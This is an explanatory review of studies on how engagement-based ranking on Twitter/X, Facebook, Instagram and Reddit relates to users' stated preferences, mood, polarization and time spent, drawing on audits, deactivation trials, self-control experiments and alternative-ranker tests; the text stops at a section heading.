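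Participants also reported how each post made them feel. The ranked feed made them angrier (0.27 SD), more anxious (0.12 SD) and sadder (0.09 SD), but also happier (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness and less anger, anxiety and sadness, because Twitter tested its rankers for retention and pleasant feelings seemed likely to bring people back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that the data didn't support.

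Whether the ranked feed worsened people's mood depends on how one combines the feelings measured. On the survey's scale from 0 to 4, happiness rose by 0.085 points, anger by 0.107, anxiety by 0.051 and sadness by 0.032. Subtracting the average rise in the three unpleasant feelings from the rise in happiness gives a net improvement of about 0.02 points, while subtracting the sum of those three rises gives a net decline of about 0.1.

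The political results are clearer. Participants saw anger in 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed. Ranked posts also attacked the opposing political side more often (0.24 SD), and reading them lowered participants' opinion of their political opponents (−0.17 SD). Because readers can misjudge an author's tone, the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts, with similar results.

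The sample was younger and more left-leaning than Twitter's American users. About 77% of participants leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. People who install a researcher's browser extension for $10 may also differ from other users in less visible ways.

### How to read the small overall difference

The result counts against the strong claim that engagement ranking fills feeds with things people don't want. Participants wanted almost two-thirds of the ranked posts and rejected 13%, the same share as in the newest-first feed. Matching the newest-first feed was an achievement because participants had chosen the accounts in it, while more of the ranked posts came from strangers. People the participant didn't follow wrote 43% of the ranked posts, compared with 31% in the newest-first feed, where such posts presumably arrived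 mostly as reposts.

The result fits better with the weaker claim that ranking by engagement changes what people do much more than it improves what they say they get from the feed. In Twitter's own long-running test, people saw far more posts a day on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. In the audit, the share of wanted posts differed between the feeds by only about two percentage points. The two results come from different years and measure different things, but participants' answers give little support for treating the extra use as a sign of much greater satisfaction.

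An average of yes and no answers can also hide large gains and losses. Someone who would be mildly pleased by a post gives the same yes as someone who would be delighted. Besbes and colleagues identified the same problem with clicks in their model. A ranker that found each user one wonderful post and nine ordinary ones might score no better than the newest-first feed.

### A simulated feed ranked by stated preference

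Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They pooled each participant's posts from both feeds, ranked them by answer (yes, then indifferent, then no), broke ties at random and kept the top ten. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is more exploratory than the main audit. The table gives differences from the newest-first feed in standard deviations (SD).

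| Outcome | Twitter's ranked feed | Stated-preference feed |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 | +1.11 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Attacks on the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 |

The first row is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the posts using the same answers they then averaged, but it shows how much room for improvement there was. On the scale from −1 to 1, the newest-first feed scored 0.51, Twitter's ranked feed 0.53, and the best ten posts from the pool 0.89. Twitter's ranker achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain. No real ranker could achieve all of it, since it would have to know the answers in advance, and some answers would probably change if the researchers asked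 again.

The simulated feed was much less angry and partisan than Twitter's, though still slightly more so than the newest-first feed. It was less partisan than Twitter's almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side were also rarer, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. A calmer feed may therefore leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. The simulated feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in its effect on participants' opinions of either side.

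The researchers tried a variant in which, when a participant wanted two posts equally, the one less hostile to the opposing side went first. Attacks on the opposing side then fell to 0.25 SD below their level in the newest-first feed, and readers no longer saw more posts from their own side. Participants' ratings of the feed stayed as high as before because reordering equally rated posts can't change the total. A platform that asks users only for a yes or a no therefore has considerable freedom to pursue other aims without going against their answers.

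Both versions drew on only about twenty posts per person, and Twitter's ranker had picked half of them. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

### Why fast choices may train biased rankers

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) explain why engagement data might misrepresent what people want. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, cognitive biases influence people more when they act quickly and intuitively, so an algorithm trained on quick or passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, is likely to learn those biases.

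Ranking can make a small bias much larger. Suppose a woman would open 10% of posts by people of her own religion and 10% of posts by others if she took time to think, but opens 12% and 8% when she scrolls quickly. A ranker trained on her quick choices gives the two groups' posts scores of 0.12 and 0.08. If it has ten posts from each group and ten places to fill, it shows her only posts from her own group, even though her quick choices favored that group by just 60:40 and on reflection she has no preference.

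Agan and colleagues found some evidence that ranking Facebook posts by engagement increased people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, where ranking by stated preference favoured the reader's own side. They suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, giving people more time to choose would reduce some kinds of bias in a feed but not others.

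### From the ranker of early 2023 to later versions of X

The audit describes Twitter's ranker as it ran in February 2023, which may have done more than predict engagement. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter was artificially boosting posts by its owner, Elon Musk, which he denied. His posts appeared 1,387 times in participants' ranked feeds and 151 times in their newest-first feeds, by far the largest increase for any account.

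Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's posts appeared in the newest-first feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179. Accounts he replied to or reposted also gained visibility, as did accounts that posted more agitating material. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for Musk's attention and for each account's verification status and posting style. Some of the audit's results may therefore reflect Musk's prominence and not appear on another platform that ranks by engagement.

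In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model labelled the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The researchers then estimated whether expressing each value made a post by a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

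The researchers compared the results with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and −1 when they are opposite. Participants' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranker promoted. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and X tended to select the posts that fitted those values less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

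To look for a cause, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did over the next 24 hours. People tended to like and repost material that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and the settings X published in August 2026 give it ten times the weight. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranker may show them more such posts, which would then draw more replies.

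This account of how the ranker goes wrong is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement. If that share applies to the 961 actions with value labels, the finding about replies rests on about 65 of them. The finding also complicates the idea that quick behaviour is the main problem, because a reply takes more effort than a like. Platform staff tend to treat actions that take more effort as better signals, but people also make an effort when they are annoyed.

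People may also want to see posts whose values they disagree with. Someone who puts caring above security, for example, may still want to read about burglaries in the next street. Epstein and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a mismatch persisted on X in late 2024, but they don't replicate Milli and colleagues' test. Neither dataset covers the ranker whose code X released in August 2026. That ranker makes about sixty predictions about each post, up from ten in the April 2023 version.

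### Young adults curating the news

In the studies of Twitter and X, a platform's ranker used people's behaviour to choose the posts they saw. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured stated and revealed preferences directly in 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, whom they surveyed and interviewed in late 2024.

Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and interact as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages, and half from high-quality ones, such as science magazines. Participants then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts, but they had not engaged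 more with high-quality posts in the mock feed.

These results can't show how common the gap is between what people engage with and what they say they value. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people about the gap, so they admitted only those who had engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that type of content at most one coin. Of the 38 people who reached that stage, 34 met this condition. But an even split of ten coins over eight posts is 1.25 each, so someone with only a mild preference for other content could easily meet it.

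In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as an undecided 18-year-old, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did (by 0.67 SD). This compares each participant's considered choices with the behaviour of many other people, so it doesn't measure whether participants' own engagement conflicts with what they value.

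Participants said the gap exists mainly because controversy attracts engagement even from people who dislike it, platforms make money from controversy, and people with strong opinions interact more and so have more influence on the ranking. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many similar ones. These explanations are informed guesses, because users can't see how the rankers work. The explanation about active users is worth testing, though, because it implies that a feed could misrepresent most people even if everyone engaged only with posts they valued.

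Two participants, however, deliberately built feeds to hold the reader's attention. Two others wanted trustworthy feeds but didn't recognise the sources, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. A platform that ranked by stated preference would have to decide how to help people who know what they want but can't tell which posts provide it.

Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, the participants' feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. This may be partly because three in ten participants were independents. Milli and colleagues also asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked what would be good for someone else, and people may recommend a more balanced feed to others than they would choose for themselves.

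### Feelings reported during the day

Experience sampling, which involves asking people how they feel several times a day, comes closer to measuring moment utility, the pleasure or displeasure of each moment. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) reports a study that sent 252 American Twitter users five short surveys a day for a week in the spring of 2021 and collected 6,218 responses. Each survey asked whether they had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes, what they had done there and why, and how they felt.

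They measured momentary wellbeing as the average of two pleasant feelings minus the average of four unpleasant ones. Their model predicts a person's present state from recent Twitter use, while adjusting for their state and Twitter use at the previous survey:

Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁

where Y is the outcome, such as wellbeing, X is Twitter use, and each term on the right has its own estimated coefficient. The model also separates differences between people from changes within one person. This matters because unhappy people may simply use Twitter more.

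Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that Twitter use was associated with lower wellbeing, more outrage and greater political polarization, but also with a stronger sense of belonging. Most of these associations held within individuals, so the same person tended to feel worse just after using Twitter than at other times. Passive scrolling was associated with lower wellbeing, social use with belonging, and looking for information with outrage. They describe the effects as similar in size to the effect of social interactions on wellbeing.

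The study doesn't establish that Twitter caused these changes. The questions about use and feelings covered the same half hour, so someone who opened Twitter because they were already upset would look like someone Twitter had upset. Adjusting for the previous survey doesn't solve this, because the surveys were at least two hours apart. The researchers also departed from the analysis they had registered in advance, so others need to replicate the results. The study compared using Twitter with not using it, so it doesn't show how much of any effect comes from the ranking.

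Lower mood and greater belonging could occur together if someone returns to Twitter for the company but feels worse from the scrolling that comes with it. A retention metric would count the visit whether or not they felt worse, and a survey of mood alone would miss the sense of belonging they came for.

### The limits of asking people what they want to see

People may want to see posts that do them no good, like the celebrity quarrels in the earlier example, or benefit from posts they would rather avoid. Participants in the Twitter audit answered the question right after each post, so their answers recorded a quick preference about one post and may have missed what they would conclude after an hour of similar posts.

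Rating posts one at a time also doesn't measure how long people stay, which is central to Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Suppose a man would say he wanted to see each of 60 videos but wishes he had stopped after 20. A survey of his first ten videos would show perfect agreement between engagement and preference. The audit's small overall difference is therefore weak evidence about overuse, the harm at the centre of the lawsuits over infinite scroll and autoplay.

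People may also give answers that make them look good. Some who enjoy political quarrels may deny it, which would exaggerate the gap between what they say and what they do. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by avoiding labels such as "divisive" and by having participants build feeds for somebody else. Self-flattering answers can't fully explain the results of the Twitter audit. Participants who mainly wanted to appear fair-minded would have rejected attacks on their political opponents, but such attacks were about as common in the feed built from participants' answers as in Twitter's own.

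A survey of one session can't show a ranker's effects over months. Anger at a post may pass within a minute or build up over time. The ranker also affects the newest-first feed used as the baseline, because people follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed and authors learn to write posts that rank well. If a year of ranking had made everyone's posts angrier, both feeds would contain the extra anger, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Live experiments that change people's feeds for weeks can track lasting changes in mood, but authors have little reason to write differently while most other users keep the ordinary feed.

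## Experiments in which people leave or limit social media

Several teams of economists have tested whether people are better off without social media by paying randomly chosen people to quit a platform for a few weeks or use it less. Ratings of single posts can't settle this, because someone who would rather not see a post may still open the app ten times a day. The economists record the payment each person demands, which measures decision utility, or how much the platform weighs in that person's choices. They also ask the same people how they feel. If choices were a good guide to mood, people who demand money to leave would feel worse after leaving.

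### What the price of quitting measures

Because free apps have no price, economists measure their value by asking for the smallest payment a person would take to go without one, known as willingness to accept. To discourage careless answers, each participant states a minimum, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. The participant receives the money and has to quit only if the offer is at least as high as the stated minimum.

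Participants do best to answer truthfully under this rule, because their answer affects whether they take the offer but not its size. Suppose the least a woman would accept to quit is $50. If she says $80 and the offer is $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $30 and the offer is $40, she has to quit for $10 less than the app is worth to her.

If a user asks for $50 to give up an app for four weeks, that price is usually taken to mean that four weeks of use bring her $50 of benefit. This holds only if she can foresee life without the app and would endorse the way she uses it. The price also leaves out how other people's use affects her when she isn't on the app.

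### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked American Facebook users what they would charge to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100, and the mean was $180 because some people wanted far more. The researchers then took 1,661 people who had asked for less than $102 and paid a random group of them to deactivate.

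Quitting freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Although they had demanded money to leave, on average they reported being happier, less anxious and less depressed afterwards, and an overall index of subjective wellbeing rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

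Weeks after the payments ended, the people who had been paid to quit Facebook were still using it much less than the other participants, and they asked for less money to leave again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much users benefit. People may have learned from the break that they needed Facebook less than they had thought. But a month away could also have weakened a habit, which would lower the amount they asked for even if they had learned nothing.

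The rise in mood also does not prove that the original prices were mistakes. Someone might accept feeling slightly worse in return for following the news and hearing from old friends, and the people who left did lose some of that knowledge. The experiment also did not test how leaving would affect the mood of people who asked for more than $102, who may have had the most to lose.

### A larger experiment before the 2020 election

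*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which two of the same economists ran with Meta and other academics. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to leave it for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of staying away for five more weeks.

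The comparison group took a short break so that the groups would differ only in the length of the break and the size of the payment. Everyone had signed up to quit and gone through deactivation, which makes it less likely that people in one group answered the surveys differently because they felt they were the ones taking part in an experiment.

Before and after the experiment, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time", and the researchers combined the three answers into an index. During the five weeks when the groups were compared, about 90% of the comparison group used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15–20% of those paid to stay away. The researchers therefore scaled up their estimates to show the effect of staying away completely. Without that adjustment, the Facebook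 effect would be about 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.06.

| Improvement from leaving, in SD | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.060 (p < 0.001) | 0.041 (p = 0.016) |
| Happiness | 0.064 (p < 0.001) | 0.044 (p = 0.030) |
| Depression | 0.039 (p = 0.018) | 0.026 (p = 0.156) |
| Anxiety | 0.028 (p = 0.110) | 0.024 (p = 0.205) |

The p-values are the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect. The mood index was one of 61 main and secondary outcomes, most of them political, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After Allcott and colleagues corrected for this, the adjusted values were 0.002 for Facebook and 0.139 for Instagram, so only the Facebook result was below the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance.

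Meta drew the study's sample, placed the invitations at the top of people's feeds, deactivated the accounts and supplied usage data, and several of its employees were co-authors. Its data let the researchers check who had stayed away, which some earlier trials could not do. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The main finding was also unfavorable to Meta.

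### How large the effects are

An effect of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

A review of 419 trials, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD. The effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and that of leaving Instagram about 15%. In the comparison groups, mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before it or in December, and the effect of leaving Facebook was more than half the size of that dip. For comparison, Republicans in the sample scored 0.48 SD higher than otherwise similar Democrats.

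Nicastro (2025) argues in *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* that such small effects are little evidence of harm. He quotes Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, who wants an effect of at least 0.21 SD before treating it as more than statistical noise, and 0.41 SD before expecting people to notice it in their lives. Ferguson adds that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

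Chance probably doesn't explain the Facebook result, since 17,802 people completed the final survey. Ferguson has a stronger point when he warns that huge samples also detect trivial relationships. If people who have just given up Facebook expect to feel better and shade their answers a little, that could produce an effect of this size, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove it. Allcott and colleagues designed the comparison group to limit this problem but say they can't rule it out. The payments also differed by $125, and the extra money might have cheered people up slightly.

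The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD. This makes it unlikely that Facebook was either severely harming the average participant's mood or improving it. Participants had agreed to leave for $25 a week and could have left without payment, yet they had stayed on a platform that slightly lowered their mood on average.

### Who gained, and what they did instead

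The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, and less than half that in the other three age and sex groups. For Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger users. These comparisons are exploratory, because the researchers had not specified them in advance and did not correct for the number of groups. The differences among the four Instagram groups were also not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.062). The result for young women fits existing concerns about Instagram, so it is worth testing again in a trial designed for that purpose.

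Heavy users didn't gain significantly more from quitting than light users, although quitting reduced their use more. People who began in a worse mood also didn't gain significantly more than others, unlike in the 2018 experiment. If time spent were a good measure of harm, heavy users should have benefited most. The result doesn't support treating time spent as a measure of either harm or benefit.

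Among participants with tracking software on their phones, those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. The 2018 study reported a bigger shift to offline activities, but it relied on participants' own estimates of how they spent their time.

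If the other apps had similar effects on mood, swapping one for another would change little. In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) therefore suggest that blocking more apps could have larger effects. They also report that their co-authors disagree about how far the results apply elsewhere.

### Other trials

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomised trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The smallest effect, 0.02 SD, came from a 151-person trial of a week without Facebook and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest, 0.47 SD, came from a 140-person trial of a week without social media and had a very wide margin of error. The average across the trials, weighted by precision, is 0.11 SD, nearly twice the new Facebook estimate. The lower estimate is more trustworthy because it comes from a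 much larger experiment, whereas small trials can easily produce large effects by chance and journals may be more likely to publish those results.

The team also checked what they would have concluded without an experiment, first by comparing heavier and lighter users and then by following changes in the same people over time. Both methods erred in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. This is another reason to be cautious about the repeated surveys of Twitter users in 2021.

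### Separating habit from lack of self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit and a self-control problem, and describes an experiment designed to measure each one. People with a self-control problem might use an app more than is good for them because they find it hard to stop. A strong habit doesn't always involve this problem, since someone may read the news every morning and have no regrets about it.

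Their model represents habit as a stock that past use builds up:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is use in period t, sₜ is the stock at the start of that period, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. The model represents self-control problems as temptation. When planning ahead, a person values use at u(x), but in the moment they act as if it were worth u(x) + γx. If γ is above zero, they use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

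In the spring and summer of 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a random 60% a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately.

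The bonus tests for habit because a payment that has ended should keep affecting use only if use in one period affects use in the next. While the bonus was in effect, it cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, the bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less.

Offering people optional limits on their own use tests for self-control problems, because someone who expects to stop at the right time has no reason to set a limit without being paid to. Of the participants given the tool, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Over 12 weeks, use among participants with the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

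Habit increases the long-run effect of temptation, since an extra half hour on an app today also makes the app more appealing tomorrow. As a simplified example, suppose that every minute cut in one period lowers use in the next by half a minute. A steady direct cut of 22 minutes then grows to 22 + 11 + 5.5 + …, or 44 minutes. Using their full model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing self-control problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the total. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song still put the share at about one-third in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*.

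The 22 minutes come directly from a randomised comparison, while the 31% also depends on assumptions about how habits decay and how demand responds to price. Most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave a larger share. But the survey guided people to choose limits that matched their ideal use, and adding such a tool to a phone without that guidance would probably have a smaller effect. The pandemic had also just begun, raising screen time. The figure covers web browsers as well as social media, so it does not show how much use comes from ranked feeds.

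People predicted their own behaviour fairly well. Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. This gives some support to the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that users know roughly what a typical visit will be like, although time spent is easier to predict than its value. Participants also correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they knew their use was habitual. But when the researchers announced the bonus three weeks in advance, people hardly cut back before it started.

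Both the bonus and the limits reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone or using it for longer than intended, and brought people closer to the amount of use they called ideal. The bonus also raised an index of wellbeing, but the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. This result is compatible with the 2020 election study, because an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one found there.

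If people would choose in advance to use social media about a third less than they do, a metric that counts minutes substantially overstates how much they want to use it on reflection. The extra use doesn't necessarily make them unhappy. Calling it a self-control problem also assumes that their advance plans should count for more than their choices in the moment.

### Paying for everyone to leave

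The experiments so far measured how much a person values staying on a platform while everyone else stays too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measure can be misleading if other people's use harms those who are not on the platform. A student who quits alone may miss invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen, which wouldn't happen if nobody used the app.

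Bursztyn and his co-authors describe a product market trap, in which people use something they wish did not exist. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 100 if the app doesn't exist, 80 if she uses it along with everyone else, and 50 if everyone but her uses it. She would want compensation worth 30 to quit alone, because that takes her from 80 to 50. But she would give up as much as 20 for everyone to quit, because that takes her from 80 to 100.

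*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. It gives current users' average valuations for a four-week break from social media.

| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Demands $55 | Demands $47 |
| The user, while the researchers also ask other participating students to leave | Demands $39 | Demands $37 |
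| All participating students at the university, including the user | Pays $24 | Pays $6 |

By the usual measure, in the first row, about 90% of users appear to benefit. The third row reverses that conclusion for the average user. For TikTok, the difference between demanding $55 and paying $24 is $79, which is the average cost of being off the app while others use it, compared with nobody using it. Students who did not use the platforms were willing to pay more than users for everyone to leave. Including them raises the average willingness to pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

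The researchers also asked people who wanted a platform gone why they kept using it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. As a check, the researchers asked about map apps, which have no social component, and only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them.

Responses varied more than the averages suggest. Instagram's average value was −$6 when everyone was to leave, but only 46% of its users gave it a negative value. Among TikTok users, 60% gave the platform a negative value, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A month's break on one campus may appeal to people who would not want the app to vanish, since they can return afterwards and still reach friends elsewhere through other accounts. Some students may also have been willing to pay for everyone to quit TikTok because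 they thought their friends would be better off, or better company, without it. That would also be a benefit of quitting together, but it is different from relief at no longer missing out.

The trap may be stronger for college students, who are heavy users with dense social lives, than for a retired person who uses Facebook to see pictures of grandchildren. Still, the experiment shows that people can individually put a high price on a product that leaves them worse off. Retention can also be high for such a product, since the student in the example opens the app every day.

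This also complicates the mood experiments, in which people left one by one while their friends stayed. They may have gained less than they would have if everyone had left, because they could still fear missing out. But they may have gained more if friends who were still logged in passed on news and gossip. In related work on a possible TikTok ban, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that a collective ban raised the value people placed on other social apps more than quitting TikTok alone did.

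### The whole product and its ranking

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed along with groups, event invitations, birthday reminders, advertisements, and the chance to post and be seen. The effect on mood combines all these changes with the effect of whatever the person does instead. A 0.06 SD improvement in mood after leaving is therefore consistent with either engagement ranking being the cause or ranking helping slightly while comparison with other people's lives does more than 0.06 SD of harm.

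A social network can lower wellbeing without an algorithm that chooses posts. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, which let economists compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, according to the summary by Allcott and colleagues. Facebook had no news feed at that time, so ranking can't explain the harm, although the Facebook of 2020 was a very different product.

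The trials also cover a narrow range of people and periods. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, and fewer than 1% completed it. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups but could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as already wanting a break. No participants were minors, although much of the public debate is about children. The breaks also lasted only weeks. Five weeks may be too short for people to rebuild friendships offline, and the novelty of a break may lift their spirits for that long and then wear off.

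## Experiments that change what the feed shows

Paying people to quit a platform tests the whole product. Researchers isolate the effect of ranking by leaving people on the platform and changing only which posts they see, or in what order. Most of these experiments were designed to study politics, so they provide more evidence about how ranking affects time spent than about how it affects wellbeing.

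### Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign. The researchers randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a reverse-chronological feed or the usual ranked feed.

People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. Fortune (2023) reported that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites.

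The chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy material on both platforms. On Facebook, it also contained less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key political attitudes.

The experiment is strong evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform, but it doesn't show whether they benefit from staying. Participants may have left the chronological feed sooner because it made posts they would have enjoyed harder to find, or because it was easier to stop using. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, we can't tell which from time spent. A mood survey would have helped only partly, because it couldn't have separated the effect of seeing different posts from the effects of spending less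 time on Facebook and more on TikTok.

Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Marketplace that a two-year experiment, or one outside the election season, might have produced different results on politics. The results on mood might also have been different, since in the months before an election people also hear about politics from television, radio and everyone around them.

### Five alternative rankers on three platforms

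A chronological feed is a crude alternative to engagement ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five other alternatives on 9,386 American adults between September 2024 and February 2025. They worked without the platforms' help, using a Chrome extension. When a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, the extension sent the first batch of posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and sent back the new feed. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged after the same delay, so slower loading can't explain differences between the groups.

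The researchers chose two of the rankers themselves and found the other three through a competition:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar material.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a Democrat taking a typically conservative position.
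- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to topics the person had seen before.

The second of these shows how a ranking formula can leave out predicted engagement altogether. Software gave each post scores between 0 and 1 for various qualities, and the ranker combined them as

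score = B − ½P − ½T

where B is the average of six constructive qualities, P averages manipulative ones such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T averages toxic ones such as insults and threats. Suppose a thoughtful but vicious post has B = 0.5, P = 0.4 and T = 0.6. Its score is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0, so it ranks below a bland post with B = 0.2 and no bad qualities. The formula had no term for whether anyone would click. It could only rearrange posts that the platform had already selected, though, so engagement still influenced what people saw.

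Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a standard set of five statements about the past two weeks. Participants reported how often they had felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily life interesting. They answered before the experiment, just before the November election and in January.

In the pooled results for all five rankers, wellbeing changed by −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to +0.03. No individual ranker had a significant effect on wellbeing either. The main political result was a fall of 0.027 SD in an index of hostility between the parties.

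| Ranker | Wellbeing (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | +0.003 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | +0.013 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
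| Add News | −0.016 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

### More time on X, less on Facebook

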